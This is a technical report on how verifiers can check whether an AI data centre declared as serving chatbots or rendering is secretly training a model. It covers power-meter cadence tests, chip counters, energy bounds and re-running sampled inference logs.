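Reinforcement learning makes an operator's claim to be running inference much harder to check. A developer has a model write many answers to a large set of problems, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it may happen in a different building from the weight adjustments. The operator of the building where the answers are written could then truthfully say that it never trains anything there.

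Synthetic data production could also look like public chatbot serving on a power meter, because the chips do the same work in both cases. A model writes textbooks, worked solutions or imaginary conversations, and the developer later trains another model on them. By Couch's figure for energy per output token, and without counting the energy needed to read prompts, 50 MW is enough to produce about 600 billion tokens a day, or roughly 460 billion words.

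Generating answers can take up most of the computing time in reinforcement learning. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, because training includes a backward pass. If a developer trained on every generated token once, generation would account for about a quarter of the operations. Its share of the chips' time would be larger because memory speed limits how fast they can generate tokens.

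Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. If adjusting the weights is as efficient as pre-training, writing answers would take about 63 percent of the chips' time at the midpoints of those ranges. The share would be higher if the developer threw many answers away and lower if it trained on the same answers several times.

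No comparable figure exists for a whole company, but spending on research and development sets an upper limit. In the periods that Epoch AI covered, research and development took 60 percent of Anthropic's computing budget (for 2025), 79 percent of MiniMax's and 95 percent of Z.ai's. Those shares include output for training, along with experiments and failed models. According to Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide, final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A verifier who looked only for a long final run would therefore miss most of the computing that goes into a new model.

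Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, which limits how much computation one site can contribute. At 5 to 20 percent of peak, the invented site's H100s would do between 1.4 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. They would need about five months to almost two years to reach the 10^26 threshold, compared with 81 days at the 40 percent rate assumed earlier. But California's count includes reinforcement learning, so a few months of this work could contribute a substantial share of the total for a model that other sites had already trained.

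The verifier should check who receives the output. A public service sends its answers to many separate customers, while in reinforcement learning the answers go to a scoring program and then to the chips that adjust the weights. The operator can show how much of the text went to outside accounts without disclosing the text itself. Hidden reasoning complicates the comparison because a genuine service also generates many tokens that its users never receive.

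Frequent changes to the model's weights are another sign of reinforcement learning. A chatbot may use the same weights for weeks, but chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning need new weights as the model learns. One copy of a model the size of Llama 3 405B is about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending a new copy every hour would add 19 terabytes of traffic a day, more than all the text traffic estimated for a 50 MW chat service. A provider that hosts many models may also move weights often as demand changes, so the verifier should check whether the weights belong to known models or are successive versions of one model.

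This check wouldn't detect synthetic data production, because the model that writes the text can stay the same throughout. Repeated prompts are also weak evidence. A developer may ask a model to solve the same problem hundreds of times, but software companies also send nearly identical prompts for every customer, and agents repeat calls after a failure. Developers also test new models before release, which produces many answers that no customer sees.

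Specialised hardware can't settle the question either. OpenAI designed its own chip for inference, and its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) presents the chip as faster and more power-efficient at that work. A hall full of these chips would support a claim that the site runs finished models, but they would be just as suitable for generating answers to train the next model.

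A company might also send a provider millions of prompts, pay the normal price and train its own model on the answers. The provider would be running a real serving business, so its accounts and traffic would look normal. The verifier should therefore ask what the provider's largest customers do with the output they buy, just as it asks what large GPU tenants do with the computing they rent. The operator should declare how many tokens it generated for its own training and how many for customers.

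## Whether a power meter can tell training from the declared use

A fast enough power meter can probably distinguish a large training run from chatbot serving or film rendering, because chips that train one model together raise and lower their power use in step. But the detection rates for whole sites come only from simulated data. Two studies of real chips distinguished training from other work, but neither fully tested the uses an operator might declare. Some work that operators declare honestly also makes power rise and fall in a similar way.

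### Why training makes power rise and fall

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the training examples. Every chip first runs the forward and backward passes, which keep its arithmetic units busy and its power high. The groups then exchange their results so that every copy of the weights gets the same update. During the exchange, the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power falls. No group can start on the next examples until the exchange is complete, so all the chips return to full power at about the same moment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes these two phases in runs with tens of thousands of GPUs.

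Engineers call one round of computing and exchanging data an iteration. Its length depends on the size of the model, the number of examples in each round, the network and the chips. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models training as a power swing that repeats about once a second, partly because grid monitors had linked AI data centres to oscillations near that rate. In their model, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each iteration, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. At one iteration a second, the invented site's 81-day run would have about seven million iterations.

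These swings are large. If each of the site's 36,000 H100s cut its power by 30 percent during the exchange, the site's load would fall by roughly 8 MW. If each chip fell from full power to idle, the load would fall by about 24 MW, based on the figure of 667 W per chip in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026).

A single chip's power draw barely shows the rhythm, because the chip has no others to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, each iteration changed the chip's power by only a few watts out of about 370. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power ten times a second while they trained an image model and fine-tuned a language model on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, so the servers' swings were adding up instead of cancelling out.

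*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. When most of the chips work on one training run, their power swings combine into site-wide swings large enough to put the grid and the site's own electrical equipment at risk.

Data-centre companies first noticed the problem in 2023, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). That year, Microsoft researchers compared training with inference in the company's Azure cloud to find out how many servers a given power supply could support. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) reports that training put heavy demands on the power supply, while inference was less predictable and left more room to manage power. The margins given earlier, 3 percent for training and 21 percent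 for serving, come from that work. Verifiers took up the idea later, but they need something more specific than a difference in peak power.

### Why serving and rendering normally lack the rhythm

Each server in a chatbot service, or each small group of servers that shares a model, handles its own requests without waiting for the others. Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths. The software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. One group may be processing a long prompt while another is between requests.

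Independent fluctuations in servers' power use mostly cancel out across a site. Suppose the invented site's chips sit in 4,500 servers, and each server's power swings by 30 percent. The site's total also swings by 30 percent if the servers swing together, but by less than half a percent if they swing independently, because the combined random variation grows only with the square root of the number of servers. The Uptime Institute says that inference does not produce the repeated site-wide fluctuations that training does.

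Rendering should be even less rhythmic, since each machine can finish a frame without exchanging data with the others. At the commercial farm described earlier, a typical frame took 24 seconds. If 4,500 servers each rendered such frames, about 190 frames would finish every second, at scattered moments. A simulation of water or fire that runs across several machines could have a rhythm, but it would show up in a site's total load only if such simulations filled much of the site.

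### Following a rhythm that drifts

The iterations of a real training run don't repeat at a constant frequency, so a verifier looking for a sharp peak at one frequency might miss the run. Each iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. Temperature changes alone can shift a run's speed by 1 to 2 percent over a day.

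Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed to follow the sound of ships through noisy water, and that physicists now use to search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a path, meaning a choice of one frequency in each slice, that stays on a strong signal without jumping around. The score of the best path is

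V = (1/N) × max [(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) − λ × S]

N is the number of slices, and each L is the contrast of the chosen frequency in one slice, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that slice. S is the number of steps the path takes between frequencies, each one-sixteenth of a cycle per second, and λ is the penalty per step, set at 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

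A rhythm ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3 in every slice. If it drifts by one step between each slice and the next, the path loses about 1 each time but still scores about 1.3, which is above the threshold of roughly 0.91 for declaring training. In one simulated honest case, the best path through the random fluctuations of chatbot serving scored 0.73. The method ignores fast changes in a weak rhythm because the penalty for following them would exceed the contrast gained.

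One job accounts for 90 percent of the simulated site's computing load at its peak. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the honest version, chatbot serving replaces the dominant training run and the small jobs stay. The researchers generated 200 five-minute recordings of each version and set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones.

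When training was not disguised, the test detected every run if the cadence drifted no more than moderately, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs without drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. Much of the first test's success therefore depends on tracking the cadence as it drifts.

The simulation treats the whole serving load as one group, which makes it fluctuate more than thousands of independent servers would, so that part of the test is probably harder than reality. But the researchers built the serving model themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. Published data give the training model better support, although Ko and Zhu couldn't compare it in detail with a real site because operators keep their power recordings private. Ardestani and colleagues' account of the Meta site supports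 the basic mechanism, but not the 96 percent figure.

Some ordinary training runs may also be too slow for the test. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* gives a range of one to ten seconds per iteration for large H100 runs. If iterations take longer than about 3.3 seconds, the run's main rhythm is below the lowest frequency the test searches. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer slices. A ten-second iteration repeats less than twice in a 16-second slice, so the slices might have to be ten times as long. The same number of slices would then take about 50 minutes instead of five.

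The method applies only to training that changes weights in synchronised steps, so it would miss a site that only generates answers for reinforcement learning.

### What the meter has to record

In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, and the test did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

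The averaging time matters as much as the number of readings. A meter that averages over one second includes both the high and low parts of a one-second cycle in every reading, so the readings hardly change. Even with 20 readings a second, averaging over one second cut detection to 32 percent, while averaging over half a second still allowed 94 percent. High accuracy is less important, because the simulated meter's random errors of about 0.5 percent of the average reading hardly affected the test.

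Two readings a second is the minimum, and a verifier would do better to buy a faster meter. At two readings a second, a cadence faster than once a second appears in the data at a false, lower frequency. The test can use this false signal, but many meters prevent it by filtering out fast variations. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need at least 3.4 readings a second.

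Slow readings can also make an unrelated oscillation look like training. Mughees and colleagues describe a data-centre campus in Virginia whose power equipment made the local grid oscillate about 14.7 times a second. A meter taking two unfiltered readings a second would show an oscillation at exactly that rate as 0.7 cycles a second, in the middle of the range where the test looks for training. At ten readings a second, it would appear as 4.7 cycles a second, well outside that range.

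The operator's existing monitoring probably isn't good enough to tell training from the declared use. At the Meta site, the system that collects readings from electrical equipment checks the most critical devices every three seconds at best. That is fast enough to prevent overloads but too slow to record a one-second cycle.

The best place for the meter depends on what the verifier wants to know. One meter on the main supply covers the whole site. Comparing readings from individual switchboards might show how much of the building one training run occupies, because chips in the same run should produce the same cadence at every switchboard that supplies them. This would be especially useful at a rental site with many tenants, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real site. The Meta site has about 60 main switchboards, each supplying up to about 3 MW, so a 50 MW site of the same design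 would have about 20.

### How many false alarms an honest site would cause

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, a site running only its declared use would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Over 90 days, it would cause about 260. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is about 94 percent.

A verifier could check a single site by counting the five-minute windows that trigger the test each day. An honest site would trigger it in about three windows, while an undisguised training run would trigger it in at least 276. Screening many sites using one window from each is harder. If one site in a hundred is training, this check would produce on average about one false alarm for every correct one, so an inspector who responded to every alarm would visit an honest operator about half the time.

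Kimpson and colleagues reduce the problem by combining windows. They rank each window's score against the scores of 5,000 honest windows and convert the rank into a factor. The factor is about 35 for a window that scores higher than all 5,000, 5 for one that only just reaches the top 1 percent, and below 1 for a typical honest window. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows with a factor of 35 would be enough, so a clear training run could trigger the alarm in ten minutes. Five windows that only just reached the top 1 percent would trigger it in 25 minutes.

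In theory, the combined test has less than a 0.1 percent chance of raising a false alarm at an honest site, however long it runs. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with that limit. When the simulated operator disguised its training, the test still caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, the most effective disguises needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

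A verifier probably shouldn't run one test for months, because honest work keeps pushing the product down. If training then began, the product would have to rise again before the test could flag it. Restarting the test each day avoids this delay but adds a daily chance of a false alarm at each honest site. If that chance is 0.1 percent, a verifier watching 100 honest sites would get about one false alarm every ten days. That should be manageable if the verifier's first response is only to ask the operator for an explanation.

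Combining windows works only if their errors are mostly unrelated. Suppose a cooling system at an honest site varies twice every three seconds for a week. It could trigger the test in all 2,016 windows, and the combined test would raise a false alarm within the first half-hour. More data would only make the verifier more certain that the rhythm exists. The 0.1 percent figure is therefore reliable only after the verifier has recorded the site, or one very like it, during work that the verifier knows isn't training.

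### Honest work with a regular rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of work that don't train a model and gave the power readings to three classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories). All three had earlier separated training perfectly from a simulated serving load, but they labelled nearly every example of the five other kinds of work as training.

| Simulated work that does not train a model | Share labelled as training |
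| --- | --- |
| Power controller that switches regularly | 100% |
| Non-AI program with a regular cycle | 100% |
| Serving with requests that arrive in regular bursts | 100% |
| Calculating weight changes without applying them | 97–100% |
| Training steps whose results the software discards | 100% |

A hardware test could include the last two, though they may seem odd things for an honest operator to do. They also limit the method, because no analysis of power readings can separate two kinds of work that produce the same readings. A more expensive meter at the same point won't help.

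For a chatbot company, batch inference is the work most likely to be mistaken for training. If every server works through its own queue, the site should have no common rhythm. But if a system sends out equal-sized batches and waits for all of them to finish before sending more, the servers' power draw would rise and fall together. Some companies also use one pool of servers to read prompts and another to write the answers. Under steady demand, the prompt-reading pool might repeat similar bursts of work. Kimpson and colleagues name both cases as possible sources of a training-like cycle but did not measure either.

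Vercellino and colleagues measured batch inference on real chips, but on only one server at a time. The server's power rose quickly and then stayed high or slowly declined, with pronounced dips in a few runs. The scheduling software determines whether thousands of servers would vary together, so a verifier should ask to see how the operator divides up its queues.

Power controllers on individual chips are less of a concern at a large site. On the single A100, the chip's power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever its load varied. Each chip has a separate controller, so these variations should mostly cancel out. Across 36,000 chips, they would grow only about 190-fold, while a synchronised training swing would grow 36,000-fold. A shared controller that limits power for a whole hall is more of a concern because it can change the power of all the chips at once.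 Mughees and colleagues list such controllers, along with chillers and pumps that cycle together, among the things that can vary over periods of one to ten seconds.

A verifier could list the rhythms that each site's own equipment produces, as physicists who search for gravitational waves do for their instruments. It would need to record the cooling system and power equipment separately while the chips were idle or doing known work. Batch inference can explain swings on the meter only if the job logs contain batches that start and finish at the same rate as the swings.

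The meaning of a detection also depends on what the operator declared. If the operator declared only film rendering, a strong, unexplained training cadence would contradict the declaration. At a chatbot site, the operator might be able to explain the cadence with batch work. At a GPU rental site, the cadence would be unsurprising, and the verifier would still have to determine the run's size. Other tenants' work does not necessarily hide a run. In the simulation, the three classifiers caught every run that shared its meter equally with unrelated work.

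### When batteries smooth the load

Operators have a good reason to remove the rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Large groups of generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against one another, typically once every one to ten seconds. A training run whose power draw rises and falls at the same rate can make the swing worse. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert about large computing loads. According to Mughees and colleagues, NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause this kind of oscillation.

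Grid rules may soon require data centres to smooth their power draw. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposed connection requirements that would limit how far and how fast a data centre's load may oscillate. Researchers are designing equipment to meet such limits. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026), for example, proposes using a battery and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but can release it faster, to absorb the variations that most harm the grid.

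A meter on the grid connection may therefore become less useful to a verifier as sites grow. In the simulation, electrical equipment that removed half of the swing around the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Equipment that removed at least 90 percent of it could cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. A battery large enough to level the load completely would leave no swing to detect.

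Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. The verifier could also meter the battery. To cancel a power swing that repeats every second, the battery has to charge and discharge once a second, so its power shows the same rhythm. Either meter can stay outside the servers if the battery serves a whole building or a row of racks.

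Newer equipment moves the smoothing closer to the chips. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes energy storage and other smoothing features inside each rack, so the meter would have to go inside the rack too. But metering a few racks, chosen by the verifier and changed from time to time, could be enough to find a run that fills much of the site, because the racks in a synchronised run should all have the same cadence.

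Some smoothing happens on the chips themselves. Ardestani and colleagues tested software that removed training's power swings from an entire Meta site and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. Oracle, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, uses software for the same purpose. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* argues that the built-in smoothing equipment in some Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, and is not a practical long-term solution. When the chips' own power is steady, moving the meter closer may not recover the training cadence. The verifier could ask for a short measurement with the smoothing turned off, if the grid operator agrees, or rely on other evidence.

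Smoothing equipment at a site declared as serving only chatbots is a reason to ask why it is there, since ordinary serving shouldn't need it. The reason may well be innocent. The equipment may have come with the racks, the grid company may have required it, or the operator may have planned to rent space later to developers who train models. A flat reading at such a site is therefore neither a sign of cheating nor evidence that no training took place.

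### What measurements of single chips add

Gargiulo and Kulp used their probe on a single H200 to make 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of various training runs, 170 were of inference, and 250 were of non-AI work or an idle chip. The AI recordings used 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

Their classifier first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. The 97 percent accuracy mentioned earlier is for models that were new to it. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, which is below the probe's full speed but thousands of times as fast as the site meter in the simulation.

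The 97 percent figure doesn't directly apply to a chatbot, because in the inference recordings the chip repeatedly processed prompts but never generated an answer. Memory speed usually limits answer generation, and probably also limits the optimizer step that distinguishes training in these recordings. Answer generation could therefore look more like training than prompt processing does, or it could have a distinct pattern that makes it easier to recognise, and the experiment can't show which.

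The figure is even less informative about rendering, because the 25 non-AI tasks were mostly short routines such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices, and none was a renderer. To check a rendering claim this way, a verifier would first need recordings of real renderers on the same type of chip.

A verifier would need probes on only a few chips. Suppose a tenant used 10,600 of the invented site's 36,000 H100s, the number needed for a nine-month run of 10^26 operations. If the verifier probed ten randomly chosen chips, the chance that at least one was the tenant's would be about 97 percent. With 20 probes, it would be 99.9 percent. The classifier could still be wrong about some of those chips, so the verifier should repeat the measurements before accusing anyone.

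Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own counters instead of extra probes. They recorded nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. One reading a second is too slow for the site-wide cadence test, but the counters besides power provide information that a power meter lacks. The study covered 1,404 runs: 867 training, 352 inference and 185 other work. Some runs had language models generate real answers, and 36 were rendering or video processing.

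The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the non-training examples as training. The researchers also left each of nine GPU models out of the classifier's training data in turn, then tested the classifier on the omitted model. Accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99 percent for all nine. A verifier could therefore prepare a classifier before a new chip arrives at a site, if it has data from a good range of older chips.

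The evidence on rendering is thin, with only 36 rendering and video runs. Even if the classifier had labelled all of them correctly, the true error rate for such work could be as high as about 8 percent. There is much more evidence on chatbots, from 264 language model runs. A verifier should therefore have more confidence in this method at a serving site than at a render farm.

If the invented site's declaration were true and the classifier checked all 36,000 chips, a 3 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 1,100 chips wrongly flagged at any given moment. A real training run should look different, because the same large block of connected chips would stay flagged for days or weeks. The verifier should look for such blocks and ignore scattered chips that the classifier flags once.

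A cloud company could use the counters to check its tenants, who normally control only their own software. Rahman and Tajdari say that before a verifier could use them to check the operator itself, the chips would need a protected way to read the counters, a digital signature on the readings, and a check that the operator hasn't altered the monitoring software.

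## Whether the declared amount of work can be confirmed

An operator's declaration can be true and still leave something out. The company at the invented site may run a real chatbot service and keep accurate records of it, while using some of its chips for a training run it doesn't mention.

To find such a run, the verifier has to estimate the site's total computing and subtract the declared work. An energy reading gives only a wide range for that total. Re-running samples can confirm much of the declared work, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else.

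### Why one energy reading fits many amounts of computing

A chip's power draw has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws for anything other than arithmetic, such as leakage in its circuits. On a site meter, it also includes cooling. Over a day or a month, the total energy used likewise equals the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. The meter measures only this total, so the verifier also has to know the overhead and the energy per operation to work out the number of operations.

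The table shows two invented jobs that each run on one chip for an hour. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| | Job A | Job B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per operation | 2 pJ | 1 pJ |
| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Power used for computing | 200 W | 200 W |
| Overhead | 100 W | 100 W |
| Energy used in an hour | 0.3 kWh | 0.3 kWh |
| Operations in an hour | 3.6 × 10^17 | 7.2 × 10^17 |

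Job B does twice as much work for the same energy, and a more accurate meter would not help to tell them apart.

Real chips vary by at least this much. When Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100, operations on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ each. Most of that difference came from the data, because a transistor uses energy when it switches and some numbers cause more switching than others. The number format mattered far more. Across all the formats tested, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 pJ for the lowest-energy 8-bit operations to 19.5 pJ for the highest-energy 32-bit ones, a 25-fold difference.

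Energy per operation also rises with the square of the chip's voltage. The researchers could not control the voltage, so they estimated its effect at about 1.5-fold. Clock speed has no direct effect on energy per operation, because a faster clock raises the power draw and the number of operations in proportion. But chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, so a verifier who knew the clock speed could work out the voltage.

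If the energy H100s use per operation varied twofold in the same way, half as many operations could use the same energy as 10^26 operations at the hypothetical site.

### How much undeclared work a reading can miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most undeclared work that could go undetected in an energy reading. They assume that the declared work really ran and that the verifier has confirmed its number format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could have needed with every uncertain quantity at its highest. This protects honest operators from false alarms. But the declared work may have needed much less than that maximum, which would leave enough energy for undeclared work.

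The chip's spare time sets a second limit, since undeclared work has to fit around the declared work. The smaller of the two limits applies:

H = min[ h × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ r₃ + b, g × (1 − h) ]

H is the largest amount of undeclared work that the reading cannot rule out, as a multiple of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The declared work takes up a share h of that capacity and needs between r₁ and r₂ of energy per operation, while undeclared work needs at least r₃. The term b allows for uncertainty about the overhead, and g is how much faster the chip runs in the format of the undeclared work than in the declared format.

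For 16-bit declared work on the A100, r₁ and r₂ are 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. The lowest-energy 8-bit operation adds 0.51 pJ, which gives r₃. Uncertainty of 41 W in the overhead makes b about 0.26, and g is 2 because the chip's rated speed doubles with 8-bit numbers. As h rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, and both equal 1.16 when h is about 0.42. If the declared work fills the chip, no time is left and H is zero.

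The figure of 1.16 means that the reading could fail to rule out 16 percent more work than the chip could do in a full day of 16-bit operations. It can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster. The figure is a cautious upper limit because it is calculated with every quantity at its worst value at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. In the laboratory, the largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip and test is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

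Extra knowledge narrows the range. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
| --- | --- |
| The energy reading and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, measured by re-running it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work would resemble parts of a real language model | 0.071 |
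| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the work causes the largest drop because it replaces a wide range of possible energy use with a measurement. The verifier's chips may still differ slightly from the operator's. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, and the figure of 0.34 allows for a slightly larger gap. If the verifier used chips from another maker, the figure might be about 0.54.

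Re-running the work helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody can yet check from outside. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock.

The third row is an assumption about what the undeclared work would be. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments did nothing useful, while real language-model layers needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much. The assumption is reasonable for a verifier looking for a training run, but the researchers tested only two versions of one layer, and some other useful work may need less energy per operation.

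The verifier can exclude undeclared work above about 5.9 percent of capacity. Most of that limit comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted measurement of the overhead at the site would lower the limit to 3.0 percent.

Even a small share of a large site's capacity can do a lot of computation over time. If the same figures applied to the 36,000 H100s at the invented site, 34% of their peak capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 96 days, and 5.9% would do so in about 18 months. An 18-month run makes little sense at today's rate of progress, but it might if a treaty had slowed that progress.

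The calculation is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of the bound for a whole site. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, but an outside meter would include cooling and electrical losses, which would make the overhead less certain and the range wider.

### Estimating a training run's size from power

Energy readings are more useful when the verifier already knows what kind of work produced them. In one experiment, a researcher ran 88 versions of a short language-model training job on a workstation with two older Nvidia chips (V100s). The researcher used two-thirds of the runs to work out how readings from the chips related to the number of operations, then estimated the number of operations in the remaining runs.

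Estimates from a simple formula based on power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1 percent. With power alone, the error fell to 12.9 percent. A small neural network reduced it to 10.4 percent.

These errors are much smaller than one might expect from the bound because the jobs were similar. They all used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80 percent of the time, so the energy per operation varied little. When the researcher deliberately chose unusual jobs, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. An error that large would make a run of 10^26 operations look like one of 5.9 × 10^25.

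The method would suit a GPU rental site where a tenant admits to training but says the run is below the threshold. It can't reliably determine whether a run close to the threshold is above or below it, and nobody has shown that it works on thousands of chips that share a meter. The experiment took its readings from the chips' own sensors, which a verifier could not trust if it suspected the operator.

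### Re-running a sample of the declared work

To check a chatbot service, the verifier can ask the operator to log requests and answers. The verifier later reruns a random sample of the requests on a machine it trusts and compares the results with the logged answers.

Each log entry needs the prompt, the answer, the exact version of the model and the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. For an exact comparison, the operator must also record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests it processed together at each step, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). Instead of storing all the model's internal results, the operator can keep a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, of one result from near the end of the calculation, because that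 result depends on nearly everything before it.

Storage is affordable, since the text traffic of a 50 MW chat service is only about 16 terabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting the word of customers with small amounts of data, since a large violation would require an impractical number of them to collude. The verifier would still have to check that a sample of these customers really do have little data.

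Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because the verifier's machine can process the finished text all at once, as it would a prompt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is typically 3 to 10 times as fast.

Comparing the results is hard because honest computing may not give exactly the same numbers twice. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of additions on a GPU depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor who repeats a correct calculation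 on different hardware may get a different result.

A model gives every possible next token a score, and a tiny change in these scores can put a different token first. The rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

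### Two ways to allow for rounding

Karvonen and colleagues tolerate small differences and measure how large they are. The operator's software adds random numbers to the token scores and picks the highest total. Using the same seed, the verifier adds the same random numbers to its own scores. It then calculates, for each token in the answer,

d = total for the verifier's choice − total for the operator's choice

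If both machines choose the same token, d is zero. When rounding changes the choice, d is usually small, but it tends to be larger when a different model was used. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. The method needed 300 tokens (about 225 words) to detect almost perfectly when the provider had used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. A compressed or smaller model needs less computing than the declared one, so a verifier who missed the substitution would credit the operator with work that its chips never did.

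Differences between chips made small changes harder to detect. With the largest model and a mixture of chips, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the software chose words. That setting hardly affects the amount of computing, so missing the change is unimportant for confirming the declared amount of work.

The operator can also store fingerprints, which are compressed versions of the model's internal numbers. In the best cases, these fingerprints detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, because someone can calculate fingerprints for text from any source. To check how the operator produced an answer, the verifier still needs the seed and the token comparison.

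Cankaya aims for an exact match instead. In repeated runs with the same chip model, software and settings, the results were normally identical to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes calculating them. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip models. For one part of a small language model, all 71 million values the program calculated matched those from the GPU.

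An exact comparison can also reveal some undeclared work. The number of requests in a batch can affect rounding, so a mismatch may show that the chip was handling more requests than the operator recorded. This works better for writing answers than for reading long prompts, where batch size often made no difference to the results. Some newer software gives the same results for every batch size, which makes this check impossible. Cankaya suggests that a verifier could require software whose results still vary with batch size.

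Cankaya tested the exact method only on Nvidia chips, and the imitation program doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do. Training is harder to reproduce because its backward pass may use more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the operator lied. A fault in Anthropic's service once kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and it went unnoticed for weeks. The service's answers during that time might well have failed a check like this.

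### How many samples are enough

If a share p of the log entries is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. With 3,200 samples, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false entry even if only one in a thousand is false. A hidden training run would need a much larger share of the site's computing than that. If a tenth of the entries were false, 50 samples would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one. The verifier would still have to recognise the entry as false when re-running it.

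Checking takes little computation. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. A single H100 would finish this in less than three hours at the rate assumed earlier.

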